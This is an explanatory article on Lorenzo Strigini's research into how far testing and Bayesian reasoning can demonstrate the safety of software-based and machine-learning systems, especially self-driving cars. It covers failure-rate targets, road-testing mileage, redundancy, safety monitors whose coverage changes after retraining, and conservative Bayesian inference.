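# Lorenzo Strigini on what can be proved about the safety of machine-learning and autonomous systems

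## Why some safety requirements are too strict to prove by testing

Lorenzo Strigini is a professor of systems engineering who studies how far the evidence about a computer system justifies trusting it with people's lives. He worked at Italy's National Research Council before joining the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, in 1995, and he directed the centre from 2012 to 2024, according to his university staff profile, *Lorenzo Strigini*. The list of his work in the university's repository, City Research Online's *Items where City Author is "Strigini, Lorenzo"*, had 87 entries in July 2026, most of them written with colleagues. They deal with engineered systems such as road vehicles, aircraft, nuclear protection systems, medical devices, and software that helps radiologists read mammograms. No title concerns language models, so anyone who applies his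 conclusions to them is going beyond the work listed there.

Strigini studies dependability, the degree to which people have good grounds to rely on a system. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) includes reliability, safety, security and availability under the term. Bev Littlewood, of the same centre, is his co-author on much of the work below. Flight controls work continuously, so engineers count their failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so the relevant measure is its probability of failure per demand, the chance that it fails on one occasion when it has to act. One flight or one car journey can also count as a demand. Such figures and the reasoning behind them are brought together in a safety case, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines as a structured argument,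 with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment.

Hardware parts wear out and break at random, but software fails because of mistakes in its design or, in a system trained on data, imperfect learning. Engineers call these failures systematic, and they recur whenever the triggering situation recurs. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2000 that probability still applies to such failures, even though a program either contains a given fault or does not. Nobody knows which faults remain in the program or when an input will next trigger one. The user therefore cannot predict the failures, and probability is the natural way to describe that uncertainty.

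Some requirements set this probability extremely low. The best known, for civil airliners, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also cite a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure must be below 10⁻¹² per hour. They call such levels ultra-high dependability. In practice, a requirement is ultra-high if no feasible amount of testing before use can confirm that a system meets it. Such figures are not absurd, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

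### Why he asks for a number

In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a 2021 talk on autonomous vehicles, Strigini argued that a goal such as "improve road safety", or killing fewer than some number of extra people a year, is already quantitative. Somebody therefore has to check on rational grounds whether investment in hazard analysis, good design and verification is likely to achieve it. Many engineers scoff at requests for a probability of accident, and he paraphrased their advice as being to stop making up numbers and invest in those activities. His slide called this advice "wrong", although he accepted that the investment is necessary. He thinks the check matters most for novel and complex systems, where past practice offers the least reassurance.

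People disagree about how safe automated cars should have to be. The obvious standard is that they be no more dangerous than human drivers, though Strigini wondered whether the average should include drunk and crazed drivers. Some people want cars 10 to 100 times safer than that. Others would accept a small improvement. Strigini cited an estimate by Kalra and Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, that soon introducing cars that eliminate 10% of current fatalities would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that eliminate 90%. He added that the public may dislike having the risk moved onto people who cannot control it. For his own calculations he used "just as good on average", or roughly one death per 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile), which is the most lenient target he listed but still very hard to demonstrate.

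### The 1993 argument

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their 1993 paper with the airliner requirement in mind. They examined how much each available kind of evidence could prove before a system enters service.

Reliability growth models were the most mature technique. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and the model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate current reliability. In the paper's example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was about 289 units of execution time after 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had raised it less than fourfold, because faults that often cause failures tend to be found early. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so each takes a long time to find and fixing it improves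 reliability only slightly. Data on some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one, and only a long run without failure can give confidence that it hasn't.

So consider the best possible news, a test with no failures at all. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the assessor starts with no opinion about the rate, treating every value as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is then

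R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another million is about one in a thousand. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

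Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this starting point is unrealistic, because assessors are seldom so ignorant. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must give it a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points. Nearly all the confidence has to come from sources other than the test, which Littlewood and Strigini look for in the rest of the paper.

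One candidate is redundancy. Engineers get reliable hardware from unreliable parts by running several in parallel, and they use a structural model to calculate the reliability of the whole from that of the parts. The software equivalent is design diversity, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a mechanism compares their outputs. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand, independently, both would fail together on one in a million. But experiments found much smaller gains than independence would predict. Teams make similar mistakes. Even when they don't, some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version independently fails one time in ten. Each version still fails on one input in a thousand overall, but both fail together on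 one in ten thousand, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all inputs. An assessor has to run the system to measure how often the versions actually fail together, which again requires too much testing.

Good engineering practice can't prove that a system meets such strict requirements either. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this optimistic, because it treats a new project as similar to the old ones, and no accepted measure of similarity between software projects existed. Formal proofs of correctness can contain errors, though better tools may reduce them.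 They also apply to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Improving a trusted design in small steps helps when the parts interact simply, but in some large programs each new fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

Combining several weak sources of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone. In the same mathematics, the modest belief that a good development record justifies becomes the starting belief for the test, which then raises it slightly. Littlewood and Strigini judged that the result would still not come much closer to ultra-high levels. Better statistical methods would not solve this, because there is too little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini saw more promise in designing the wider system so that it does not need ultra-high dependability from its software. British nuclear guidance of the time took this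 approach. Assessors could never assume a probability of failure on demand better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection.

### The same sum for cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, brought the problem to self-driving cars with classical statistics. If a car causes deaths at a rate p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1−p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). To claim with confidence c that the rate is no higher than p, the tester needs enough miles to push that chance down to 1−c. Solving for n gives

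n ≈ −ln(1 − c) / p

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is about 3.0 divided by the 2013 rate. The 1993 model leads to the same formula if the assessor again starts by treating all rates as equally likely. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

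The formula shows how quickly the amount of testing needed grows as the target gets stricter. The last row below uses a requirement that Strigini (2025) gave as an example of ultra-high dependability in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Miles needed with no such event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries at the human rate (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
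| Deaths at the human rate (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Deaths at a tenth of the human rate | 2.75 billion | 125 years |
| One death per 10 billion miles | 30 billion | about 1,370 years |

These figures are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars with the human fatality rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years, before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%. Testing can settle claims about common events fairly quickly, as the injury row shows, but deaths are too rare for testing to be practical.

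In December 2025, a member of the System Safety mailing list dismissed the RAND analysis as simplistic assumptions fed into a basic formula. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended its conclusion but agreed that its assumptions, that the car, the roads and the pattern of driving all stay the same, are normally false. He argued that the formula describes the best case, in which every mile driven is relevant to every future mile, so a safety claim that fails there is overoptimistic by any standard. He thought it more realistic, though, to ask how much driving adds to the confidence developers have before they start, since nobody builds a car without precautions.

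### What changed after 1993

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message was still valid and that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to achieve 10⁻⁹ failures per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for that of the Sizewell B nuclear plant twenty years earlier. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges each result were trustworthy, rather than whether the tests were long enough.

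The main change they said they would make if they were rewriting the paper was to put far more weight on epistemic uncertainty (the doubt about whether a safety claim is true at all) and to express that doubt as a probability too. They also said that supporters and critics alike had wrongly credited them with setting fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, on the reliability that could be claimed for any software. An assessor can support a claim at a particular level of confidence, and the feasible combinations of claim and confidence differ between a protection system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic network.

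Testing can support modest claims. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B needed a probability of failure on demand no higher than 10⁻³, because a hard-wired secondary system backed it up, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the formula above, only about 4,600 failure-free demands are needed to support such a claim at 99% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, used that example against Daniels and Tudor (2022), who would drop most of the statistics. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor had objected that a program's chance of failing is not constant from one run to the next. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours and failed the next day. Littlewood and Strigini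 called this a textbook sampling mistake, since a proper test covers the dates on which the program will run. The reply is fair, but it relies on testers knowing which features of the world to sample, and an open road has many. If anything, the leap-year example strengthens the 1993 conclusion, because failure-free hours can be even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Daniels and Tudor preferred to rely on the aviation industry's software development guidance, which they believed nearly 30 years of service had shown to be sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is itself a statistical argument, but without the numbers. Supporting it would require showing that most certified systems had achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the guidance was the reason. They agreed that the flying record is extraordinarily impressive and that some aircraft software may well have reached ultra-high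 reliability. But that evidence came from massive use in service, and a regulator has to decide before a system enters service. Strigini still holds this position. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that, for some systems, successful operation before deployment cannot provide enough assurance.

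## Why machine learning weakens the usual evidence

Makers of conventional critical software can't prove it safe enough by testing, so they get most of their confidence from how they design and build it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the usual steps. Engineers work out what could go wrong, write requirements to prevent it, and turn those into a specification of what each part of the system does. They then check that the specification meets the requirements, that the code matches the specification, and that any code the requirements didn't call for, such as unused functions in a software library, can do no harm. Industry standards prescribe this process, often in great detail.

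The developers of a neural network choose a general structure and a set of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. The network's behaviour depends on those weights, and nobody can trace a given weight back to a requirement the way a line of conventional code can be traced. Often there is no full specification either, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote a slogan in the field, "data is the new specification".

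The substitutes for code analysis are inadequate for neural networks. According to Bensalem and colleagues, some methods in 2023 could guarantee that small changes to an input would not change a network's answer, but only for networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. State-of-the-art networks had millions. Testers of ordinary programs measure how many of a program's statements their tests run. For networks, they can count the neurons that the tests activate, but a higher count does not reliably mean that the tests will find more faults.

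Machine learning also changes the development process. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that engineers normally change a safety-critical system as little as possible and document every change. Makers of self-driving cars keep collecting data from their fleets and retraining their networks, without documentation of the changes that would help an assessor verify the retrained network.

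In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues concluded that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. Assessors therefore have to rely more on operational testing, which means running the system in real or realistic use and counting its failures. But operational testing is the first kind of evidence to fall short. When the paper was written, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, less than a tenth of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Zhao and colleagues hoped to make up for some of this shortfall with simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify in the conventional way if they contain no machine learning.

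### Predicting from the parts or measuring the whole

In his 2021 talk, Strigini said that methods of estimating risk fall between two extremes. In a clear-box assessment, engineers use a detailed understanding of the design to calculate the probability of an accident from the properties of its components. He considers this great for guiding design but not very trustworthy for predicting the safety of a complex system, because it requires accurate knowledge of too many things. In a black-box assessment, engineers ignore the internals, operate the system and count failures or accidents. This measures how the whole car behaves, including any interactions the designers overlooked. But it would require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which no company can complete before it sells its first car.

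Machine learning makes the clear-box calculation even harder because engineers can't derive a learned component's failure probability from its design. They can measure it, but they still need to know how the component's failures combine with those of the rest of the system.

### Why redundancy is hard to credit

Self-driving cars depend on redundancy. They carry several kinds of sensor, process the data in different ways and have separate safety systems. Strigini calls this redundancy essential but says it is hard to determine how much safety it adds. He pictures the situations that trigger systematic failures as "failure regions" in the space of all possible combinations of what the system encounters and its internal state. Nobody knows where these regions are, how much those of two subsystems overlap, or how often real driving enters the overlap.

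Suppose a camera system and a laser-based system each miss an obstacle in one situation out of 1,000. They might never miss the same obstacle, or they might fail in exactly the same situations, in which case both miss it one time in 1,000 and the second system adds nothing. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but this assumes the failures are independent, which is only one possibility between those extremes. Measuring each system separately, however carefully, can't narrow this range.

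Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and see no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently. They cite an accident in San Francisco as an example of a situation that could make every component fail at once. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. Combining redundant sensors can also introduce new faults. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and its lidar (a laser sensor) 0.4 seconds later. Their classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and something else, so the software never predicted her path correctly.

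### Safety monitors that may be perfect

A safety monitor is a separate subsystem that detects hazardous situations and triggers a safe response, such as braking. Strigini thinks a simple monitor may be "perfect", meaning that no design fault ever makes it miss a hazard. Nobody can be certain that a monitor is perfect, because the reasoning behind that claim may contain mistakes, but an assessor can assign the claim a probability and use that probability in a conservative argument.

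For example, suppose the main controller creates a hazard on one trip in 1,000, and the assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect. Even if an imperfect monitor would miss every hazard, the probability of an accident on a given trip is at most 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the controller and the monitor fail independently from trip to trip, because the calculation already allows for an imperfect monitor that misses every hazard. Retraining the controller doesn't raise this bound as long as it doesn't make hazards more frequent, because a perfect monitor handles any hazard that any controller creates.

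The 99% is hard to justify. Strigini thinks perfection is less likely in more complex environments, partly because designers make errors and partly because they have to trade missed hazards against false alarms. A monitor that shuts down a reactor when the temperature passes a limit has an easier job than one that must brake for every child on a city street but never for a plastic bag. The monitor may also detect a hazard too late for braking to help.

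### When a safer controller makes a less safe car

If the monitor isn't perfect, its value depends on its coverage, the fraction of hazards that it detects and averts. An assessor might hope to measure the controller and the monitor separately and multiply:

accidents per trip = hazards per trip × (1 − coverage)

This would greatly reduce testing. By the formula in the previous section, showing directly that accidents happen on no more than one trip in 100,000 takes about 300,000 accident-free trips at 95% confidence. Showing that hazards arise on no more than one trip in 1,000 takes about 3,000 hazard-free trips, and showing that the monitor misses no more than 1% of hazards takes about 300 simulated hazards, all averted. Developers could then retrain the controller as often as they liked and keep the same figure for the monitor.

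Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had already explained why this fails. The situations that a checking program has to deal with depend on the program it checks, so its coverage can only be stated for a particular program in a particular use. One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of x, with a checker that raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1 or noticeably greater than x. The checker catches every mistake if the wrong answers are all like 1.3, but it may catch none if the program gives answers like 0.5 when the right answer is 0.93. Popov and Strigini remarked that engineers accept checkers as obviously good practice but argue fiercely about running several versions of a program, although both are equally hard to assess.

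With a learned controller, the program being checked keeps changing. Suppose retraining halves the hazards, from one in 1,000 trips to one in 2,000, while the monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 3%:

- Before retraining, a million trips produce 1,000 hazards. The monitor misses 10, so there are 10 accidents.
- After retraining, a million trips produce 500 hazards. The monitor misses 15, so there are 15 accidents.

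The controller is twice as safe by itself, yet the car has 50% more accidents. A fall in the monitor's coverage makes the car less safe only if the new controller also creates more of the hazards that the monitor can't handle. If training had only removed hazards that the monitor would have averted anyway, the miss rate would have risen to 2% and the number of accidents would have stayed at 10.

Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether this can happen in practice. Their controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering and braking, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). The monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked objects ahead with its own simulated lidar and braked when the car came too close to stop safely. They saved the network at five points in its training,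 as controllers C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged.

They tested each controller in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same run with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Earlier braking on a false alarm might have kept the car from meeting the hazard they wanted to test. Coverage was the fraction of the crashes that the monitor prevented on replay.

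C1 was a terrible driver, with about 0.95 crashes per kilometre. By itself, C5 was the safest of the five at every traffic level and C2 came second. With the monitor, the order was reversed and C2 made the safest car:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
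| 60 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| 30 pedestrians, 30 vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| 60 pedestrians, 30 vehicles | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In the worst case, with extra vehicles but no extra pedestrians, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. An assessor who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

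The drop in coverage is large, but the evidence that the complete car got worse is weaker. The difference in the lightest traffic is only about 4%, and the paper gives no margins of error, though the difference is in the same direction at all four traffic levels. Training from C1 to C5 did make the car safer overall. In preliminary results that Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) presented under the same title, the drop in coverage was much smaller, with the monitor preventing 82% of C2's crashes and 74% of C5's.

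The simulated car was also far too dangerous for any road, so the researchers could count plenty of crashes, but the numbers can't be used to predict how real cars behave. They said the result proves that the effect exists but doesn't show how common such surprises will be. A safety case still can't assume they won't happen. The researchers concluded that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together, quantitatively, every time the learned part changes, which is much more work than assessing each separately.

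In the replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas in real traffic needless hard braking can lead to a collision from behind. The monitor raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds of driving, which few passengers would tolerate. According to the 2021 slides, Uber had disabled the emergency braking in its Arizona car to reduce "erratic vehicle behaviour". Terrosi and colleagues also wondered whether using the monitor's alerts to train the controller would make matters worse. It might, because the controller would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor is good at detecting.

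### Building around the learned component

Robin Bloomfield, a colleague of Strigini's at City St George's, and John Rushby, of the American research institute SRI, put little trust in learned components and rely on conventional ones around them. In their report, revised in 2025, they call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which means trying to assure the learned components themselves through careful training and examination. They doubt that this can yet provide strong assurance, though they welcome the research.

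Their approach works best when a conventional guard can detect danger by itself. For example, an ordinary navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted area, and ordinary guidance can turn it back. Cars are much harder, since a guard that shares the main system's faulty model of the road will allow a dangerous action, and one with its own simple sensors may manage little beyond emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which current automatic braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

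For cars, they prefer a design with several layers, as in a nuclear plant. Learned systems drive the car and deal with most problems early, and a conventionally engineered backup intervenes as a last resort. They say such architectures can give strong assurance with "only weak assumptions" about how the learned components behave.

Strigini's work supports much of this, including the preference for simple, separately verified monitors and the refusal to assume that components fail independently. But the 2022 experiment, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not cite, suggests that the assumptions may need to be stronger. Unless the backup is perfect, its coverage depends on which hazards reach it. An extra learned layer may prevent the easy hazards and leave the backup with fewer but harder ones. The car will probably still be safer with that layer, but an assessor can't work out how much safer from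 a coverage figure measured before engineers added it. Zhao and colleagues had acknowledged a similar weakness in 2020. They treated a car's failure rate as roughly constant while its learned core changed, arguing that the safety subsystem would keep it low, but noted in a footnote that learning changes the failures this subsystem has to handle.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, who include Xingyu Zhao, the lead author of the 2020 paper, considered what anyone could actually guarantee about a learned component. They thought a "possibly perfect" network unlikely in any real application, because failures are too easy to find. They also ruled out an absolute guarantee of no failures, because the environment is too uncertain. They proposed a statistical guarantee for a network running alongside a monitor:

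P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the permitted chance that the true rate is higher. The monitor groups records of the network's past decisions into clusters of similar cases, some correct and some wrong. It accepts a new decision that resembles the correct ones and rejects one that resembles the wrong ones. Developers would estimate how often each cluster leads to a wrong verdict and how often new cases fall outside all the clusters. Bensalem and colleagues left the mathematics for combining these two estimates to future work. They noted that a monitor that rejects everything is completely safe but makes the system useless.

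They agree with Strigini that analysing the learned component alone can miss risks that arise from its interactions with the rest of the system, and they would analyse and test the whole system as well. His results suggest that developers would also have to establish the guarantee again after retraining, because it holds for one network and one mix of situations, and the retrained network makes different mistakes. Very small error rates would still be as hard to demonstrate as they are in road testing.

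## What accident-free driving can show

Road testing by itself can't prove that a self-driving car rarely kills people, so Strigini asks how much it adds to the confidence engineers already have. Bayesian inference is the standard way to calculate this. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives each possible rate of fatal accidents per mile a probability based on the car's design and verification. After the car has driven n miles without a fatal accident, the assessor multiplies the probability of each rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance that a car with that rate would have that record, and rescales the results to add up to one. This update shifts probability from higher accident rates to lower ones.

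The prior distribution is hard to justify. Good design and verification may justify saying "we are 90% sure that the car meets its target", but not a complete probability curve. The usual advice is to choose a standard mathematical function. In his 2021 talk, Strigini objected that this makes engineers "pretend they know more than they do" and can lead to seriously optimistic errors. The choice matters a great deal when a test produces few or no failures, though hardly at all when it produces many. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used three standard curves with the same average failure probability, one in 10,000. The probability that the system is at least that good is 60% on one curve, 63% on another and 83% on the third. An engineer who knows only the average has no grounds for choosing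 between them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, Strigini and his colleagues ask assessors to state only the beliefs they can defend. Many prior distributions will fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Earlier versions dealt with systems such as nuclear protection software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), which Strigini co-wrote, extended the method to cars.

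Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the death rate is at most p. The developers aimed for a much lower rate, e, and the assessor has prior confidence q that they achieved it. In the worst case for a car with a clean record:

- All of the probability q sits exactly at e. If it sat at lower rates, the clean record would count for more in the car's favour.
- All of the remaining probability, 1 − q, sits just above p. Any rate between e and p would satisfy the claim, and a car far worse than p would probably have killed someone during the test.

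With only two possible rates left, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is

q(1 − e)ⁿ / [q(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach confidence c, the car must therefore drive about

n ≈ ln[c(1 − q) / ((1 − c)q)] / (p − e)

miles without a death. The table takes p as the American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, e as a hundredth of that, and c as 95%.

| Prior confidence q | Miles needed without a death | Time for 100 cars |
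|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 144 million | 6.6 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3.2 years |
| 95% | none | none |

The figures for 10% and 90% match those that Zhao and colleagues published. The RAND calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, gives 275 million miles, so the conservative method requires less driving once prior confidence reaches about 50%.

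Driving 69 million miles without killing anyone only cuts the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%, because a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing the same. The assessor also had to start with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a stronger belief than the claim that it is as safe as they are.

These beliefs can't support a claim that the car's rate is better than e, however long it drives. Modest requirements are much easier to demonstrate. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, the goal might be one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, about 830 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 by the RAND method.

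### Deaths and disengagements

If someone dies during the test, the worst case becomes that any car meeting its goal would be as safe as a car can possibly be, because a death would then be very strong evidence that this car hadn't met it. Zhao and colleagues set the limit on safety at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for mechanical failures such as a burst tyre. With 90% prior confidence, their theorem then requires about 1.56 billion miles to support the human-level claim after one death, compared with 69 million after none. A company that attributed the death to bad luck would have to drive almost 1.5 billion more miles without another to restore its claim.

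This figure depends heavily on the limit, which seems far too low for a car in traffic, since other drivers sometimes hit cars that didn't cause the crash. If the limit equaled the developers' goal of about one death in nine billion miles, the total would fall to about 500 million miles. Without a limit, no amount of driving would restore the claim.

Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the car, are far more common than deaths. Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing. They compared each model's earlier predictions with the disengagements that followed and corrected for its bias. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommended such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety, because the latest software update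 may have broken the trend without anyone knowing until the next failure.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues added that the disengagement rate doesn't measure safety. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangers pass by luck without the driver or the car noticing them. As the car improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so they may more often fail to take over when they should. Judging companies by this rate would also encourage them to improve the rate rather than safety.

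### Where the prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggested in 2020 that assessors look at similar systems that passed similar checks, and start from the fraction that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. The assessor would lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it after failure-free simulations. The method best suits simple safety subsystems without machine learning.

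It is hard to see how this could yet justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. To know how many earlier designs had reached that level, someone would have had to observe each of them over billions of miles. The 2019paper described the problem of justifying such strong prior beliefs as unsolved, and in 2021 Strigini said that they were "not commonly believable as of now". Conservative Bayesian inference shows how much prior confidence a claim needs, but engineers still have to find evidence to justify that confidence. Partly for this reason, Strigini turned to forecasts over shorter periods of driving.

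### When a cautious calculation isn't cautious

A prior distribution that is the worst case for one question may be too optimistic for another. An assessor who asks whether the car is more dangerous than human drivers should worry most about a car that is only slightly worse, because it would be the hardest to detect. But to estimate how many deaths to expect, the assessor should worry about a much more dangerous car that has avoided accidents so far by luck.

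Suppose the car has driven 10 million miles without a death and prior confidence is 90%. Using the worst-case prior for the first question gives an expected 1.1 deaths per billion miles, but the true worst case is about 4.0. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020 that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic. Strigini's colleagues Salako and Muhammad likewise stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model.

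All the calculations above assume that each mile is an independent test, and this assumption can be wrong too. Salako and Zhao, working without Strigini, studied what happens when an assessor doubts it. They considered software that acts on demand, such as a nuclear protection system, and added a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the tests are independent, this equals the ordinary failure probability. At the other extreme it equals one, and every test repeats the first result. A program that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many there were. Something similar could happen in practice if all the tests were too easy, or if the testers' software missed failures.

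Salako and Zhao gave the possibility of such positive correlation a probability of only 5%. As failure-free tests accumulated, the conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. If the tests are independent, each further success is evidence against every failure probability above zero. But it isn't evidence against the possibility that the tests can't reveal failures, so a long enough failure-free record makes that possibility more likely.

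Their calculation leaves out the possibility that the software is perfect. Preliminary results suggested that including it brings the answer much closer to the ordinary one, which is another reason to want simple monitors that might be perfect. For cars, the practical lesson is to check that test miles include the difficult situations the cars will meet in service.

Records that count failures without saying which kind they were cause a different problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, again without Strigini, considered a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. In their most extreme comparison with finite answers, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed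 about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times more than an assessor who didn't know.

More information makes the assessor more cautious here because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so seeing that mistake is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that mistake, confidence falls to zero when it occurs, and no further testing can restore that confidence. As with the limit on a car's death rate, the answer depends on how rarely the assessor thinks a good system could fail, and evidence about that may be hard to find.

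### New software and new roads

The reasoning so far also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In his talk, Strigini asked whether a car with a software upgrade is a new vehicle with no experience. He said this "seems crazy", but that one still has to decide how much weight to give the earlier driving.

The 2020 paper does this using the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies to a move to another city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the human-level claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The new version can need more because the assessor had 90% prior confidence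 that the old version met its goal, but has no such direct belief about the new one.

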